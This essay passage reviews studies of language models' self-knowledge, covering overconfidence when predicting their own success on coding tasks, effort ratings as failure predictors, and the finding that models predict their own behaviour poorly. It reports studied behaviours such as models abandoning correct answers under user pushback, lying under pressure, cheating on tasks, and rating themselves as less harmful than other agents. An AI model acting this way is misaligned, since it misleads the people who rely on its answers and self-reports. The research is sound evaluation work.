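In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. In the first experiment, each model read 1,140 short programming tasks and, without attempting them, predicted its chance of solving each one. It attempted the tasks separately. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would pass from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at making this distinction. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend,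 so models that were better at programming weren't reliably better at judging their own programming ability.

In the second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row, each for one programming task. It earned $1 if it accepted and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined, so it had a reason to be careful. It could see all its earlier results. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, and ran 512 such sequences. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer.

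GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions and made roughly nothing throughout. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious after experiencing failure, and by the fifth offer it was accepting about half of them. Its profits rose because it was now cautious enough to use its ability to tell which tasks it could do, although that ability had not improved. Suppose a model's predictions are good enough for it to accept 70% of the tasks it can do and only 30% of those it can't. It will earn (0.5 × 0.7) − (0.5 × 0.3) = $0.20 per offer. If it is so optimistic that it accepts everything, it will earn nothing, even with the same ability.

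After a run of offers in which it could do only half the tasks, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' choices mostly made sense given their own predictions. The models lost money because they overestimated their chances of success.

In the third experiment, ten models tried to fix 499 real software faults, using up to 70 commands on each and estimating their chance of success after every command. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they later failed. Models that reason at length before they answer did no better than the others. Several Sonnet models were better at telling their successes from their failures when they reviewed the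 finished work, which suggests that a separate review is worthwhile even when the same model does it.

### Comparing models with people

Moore and Healy's distinctions also apply to language models. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested three 2024 models on groups of ten science questions at high-school, college and expert level. Like people, the models were most overconfident on hard questions, but difficulty affected their confidence less than it affects people's. Claude 3 Sonnet got 24% of the expert physics questions right, and the scores it estimated after answering were off by 65 percentage points on average.

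Asking for the estimate separately, without any answers, cut that gap to about 17 points. Producing an answer may make a model more confident in it, as it perhaps does with people. Xu and colleagues also found that telling a model to play a character, such as an expert or a layman, changed its stated confidence to fit the stereotype but didn't change its accuracy.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from 2025 or earlier with 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 engineers. It tested 15 abilities, including matching confidence to success and recognising questions one can't answer. The best model scored 66.8 out of 100 overall and the engineers 66.7, but most models did much worse than people on the tests of self-knowledge. The overall score is only a rough guide to self-knowledge, because it also covers abilities such as understanding social customs.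 One of the self-knowledge tests is a questionnaire on which the model describes itself, so it doesn't measure accuracy the way the confidence test does.

### Effort and ability as better questions

Researchers usually ask a model how confident it is. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried other questions, taken from psychological theories of how people evaluate their situation. They gave 12 models 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding, mathematics and understanding people. After each answer, the model rated its effort, understanding and ability from 1 to 10. It also rated pleasantness, self-esteem, the task's relevance to its goals, and finally its confidence.

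Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. The best rating for each model gave an AUROC 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence alone. Choosing the best rating after seeing the results makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would be in practice, but effort came out ahead often enough that this probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Effort also added the most information when Bhattacharyya and colleagues combined it with confidence. It was most useful on tasks that required reasoning, while ability and confidence were more useful for recalling facts. Ratings of pleasantness and self-esteem were almost useless for predicting failure.

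Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on whether a model has any access to its own workings. A high effort rating might only mean that the question looks hard, which a model could tell without knowing anything about itself. The rating is useful either way to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer.

All seven ratings together did better still, but only when a statistical program had learned how much weight to give each one. On hard tasks, the best such program raised the AUROC of the nine open models by about 0.17 over confidence alone, while a simple average of the ratings did worse than confidence. The program could learn the weights only from answers that somebody had already marked, so some of the improvement comes from an outside record.

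### Whether a model's predictions are about itself

A model's predictions of its own failures may reflect knowledge of itself or knowledge of which tasks are generally hard for AI systems. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) designed a test to distinguish the two. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of situations. In one set, they recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each school or university subject. Other sets covered lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and accuracy in answering questions. Each model then predicted its own results.

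They scored a prediction by how well it correlated with the model's real behaviour across situations:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing its own past results | 0.19 |
| A different model, after seeing the same past results | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
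| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information made the model's predictions more accurate. Its predictions about itself were no more accurate than its predictions about "capable AI agents in general", and the small difference between them could be chance. Models' answers about themselves fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 versus 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them, and very little knowledge of their own peculiarities.

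Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. Working from a description, they estimated a rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and they rated themselves higher than other agents when a high score was to their credit.

Most of these situations concern conduct rather than skill. In the set that measured success at answering questions, the models mostly found the same subjects hard, so a model had little to know that was specific to itself. A model's predictions about itself correlated 0.43 with its results, its predictions about AI agents in general correlated 0.40, and the average results of other models correlated 0.83. Other models' results are therefore a better guide to which subjects a new model will find hard than the new model's own predictions. But these correlations only show which subjects are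 harder, and finding out how good the model is overall requires testing it.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried training four models to predict their own behaviour from records of it. The models learned to predict the kinds of behaviour they were trained on, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. The training didn't help them predict other kinds of behaviour. James's climber faces a similar difficulty, since his confidence changes his chance of landing safely. Repeated training might conceivably bring a model's predictions and behaviour into agreement, but this isn't guaranteed.

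The 12 models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all from 2026. These three did not describe themselves detectably more accurately than smaller models did, though the results don't rule out a small improvement. Stronger models have come out since. Barkan and colleagues tested even older models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their figures for the Claude family also suggest that developers can reduce overconfidence, so the exact numbers may soon be out of date.

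### What an outside record adds

If self-ratings correlate 0.29 with skill, a high self-rating is only weak evidence of above-average skill. Suppose a surgeon rates herself above 84% of her colleagues, which is one standard deviation above average on a bell curve. With nothing else to go on, she should expect to be 0.29 standard deviations above average, or better than about 61% of them.

Suppose a surgeon has rated her own skill and also has a record of her results. The record correlates 0.8 with skill, and its errors are unrelated to those in her self-rating. The record accounts for 64% of the variance in skill between surgeons (0.8² = 0.64). Adding the self-rating raises this to about 65%, so her general opinion of herself adds almost no information once she has a good record. If she is too new to have one, she can ask how other surgeons with her training did in their first year, much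 as Blandfort and Pawar predicted one model's behaviour from that of others.

A surgeon's sense of a *particular* case is more reliable than her general opinion of her ability, for the same reason that Kruger and Dunning's students judged a test they had just taken better than their overall ability. It is most useful when she combines it with a record of results, just as Sonnet 3.5's ability to sort tasks became useful once it had a record of failures. Suppose 90% of her operations go well, and she has noted before each one whether she felt uneasy. She may find that she felt uneasy before about a third of them, and that 80% of those went well, compared with 95% of the rest. Her unease on Wednesday night would then be a good reason to call her colleague, whereas without the notes she could not tell whether it meant anything.
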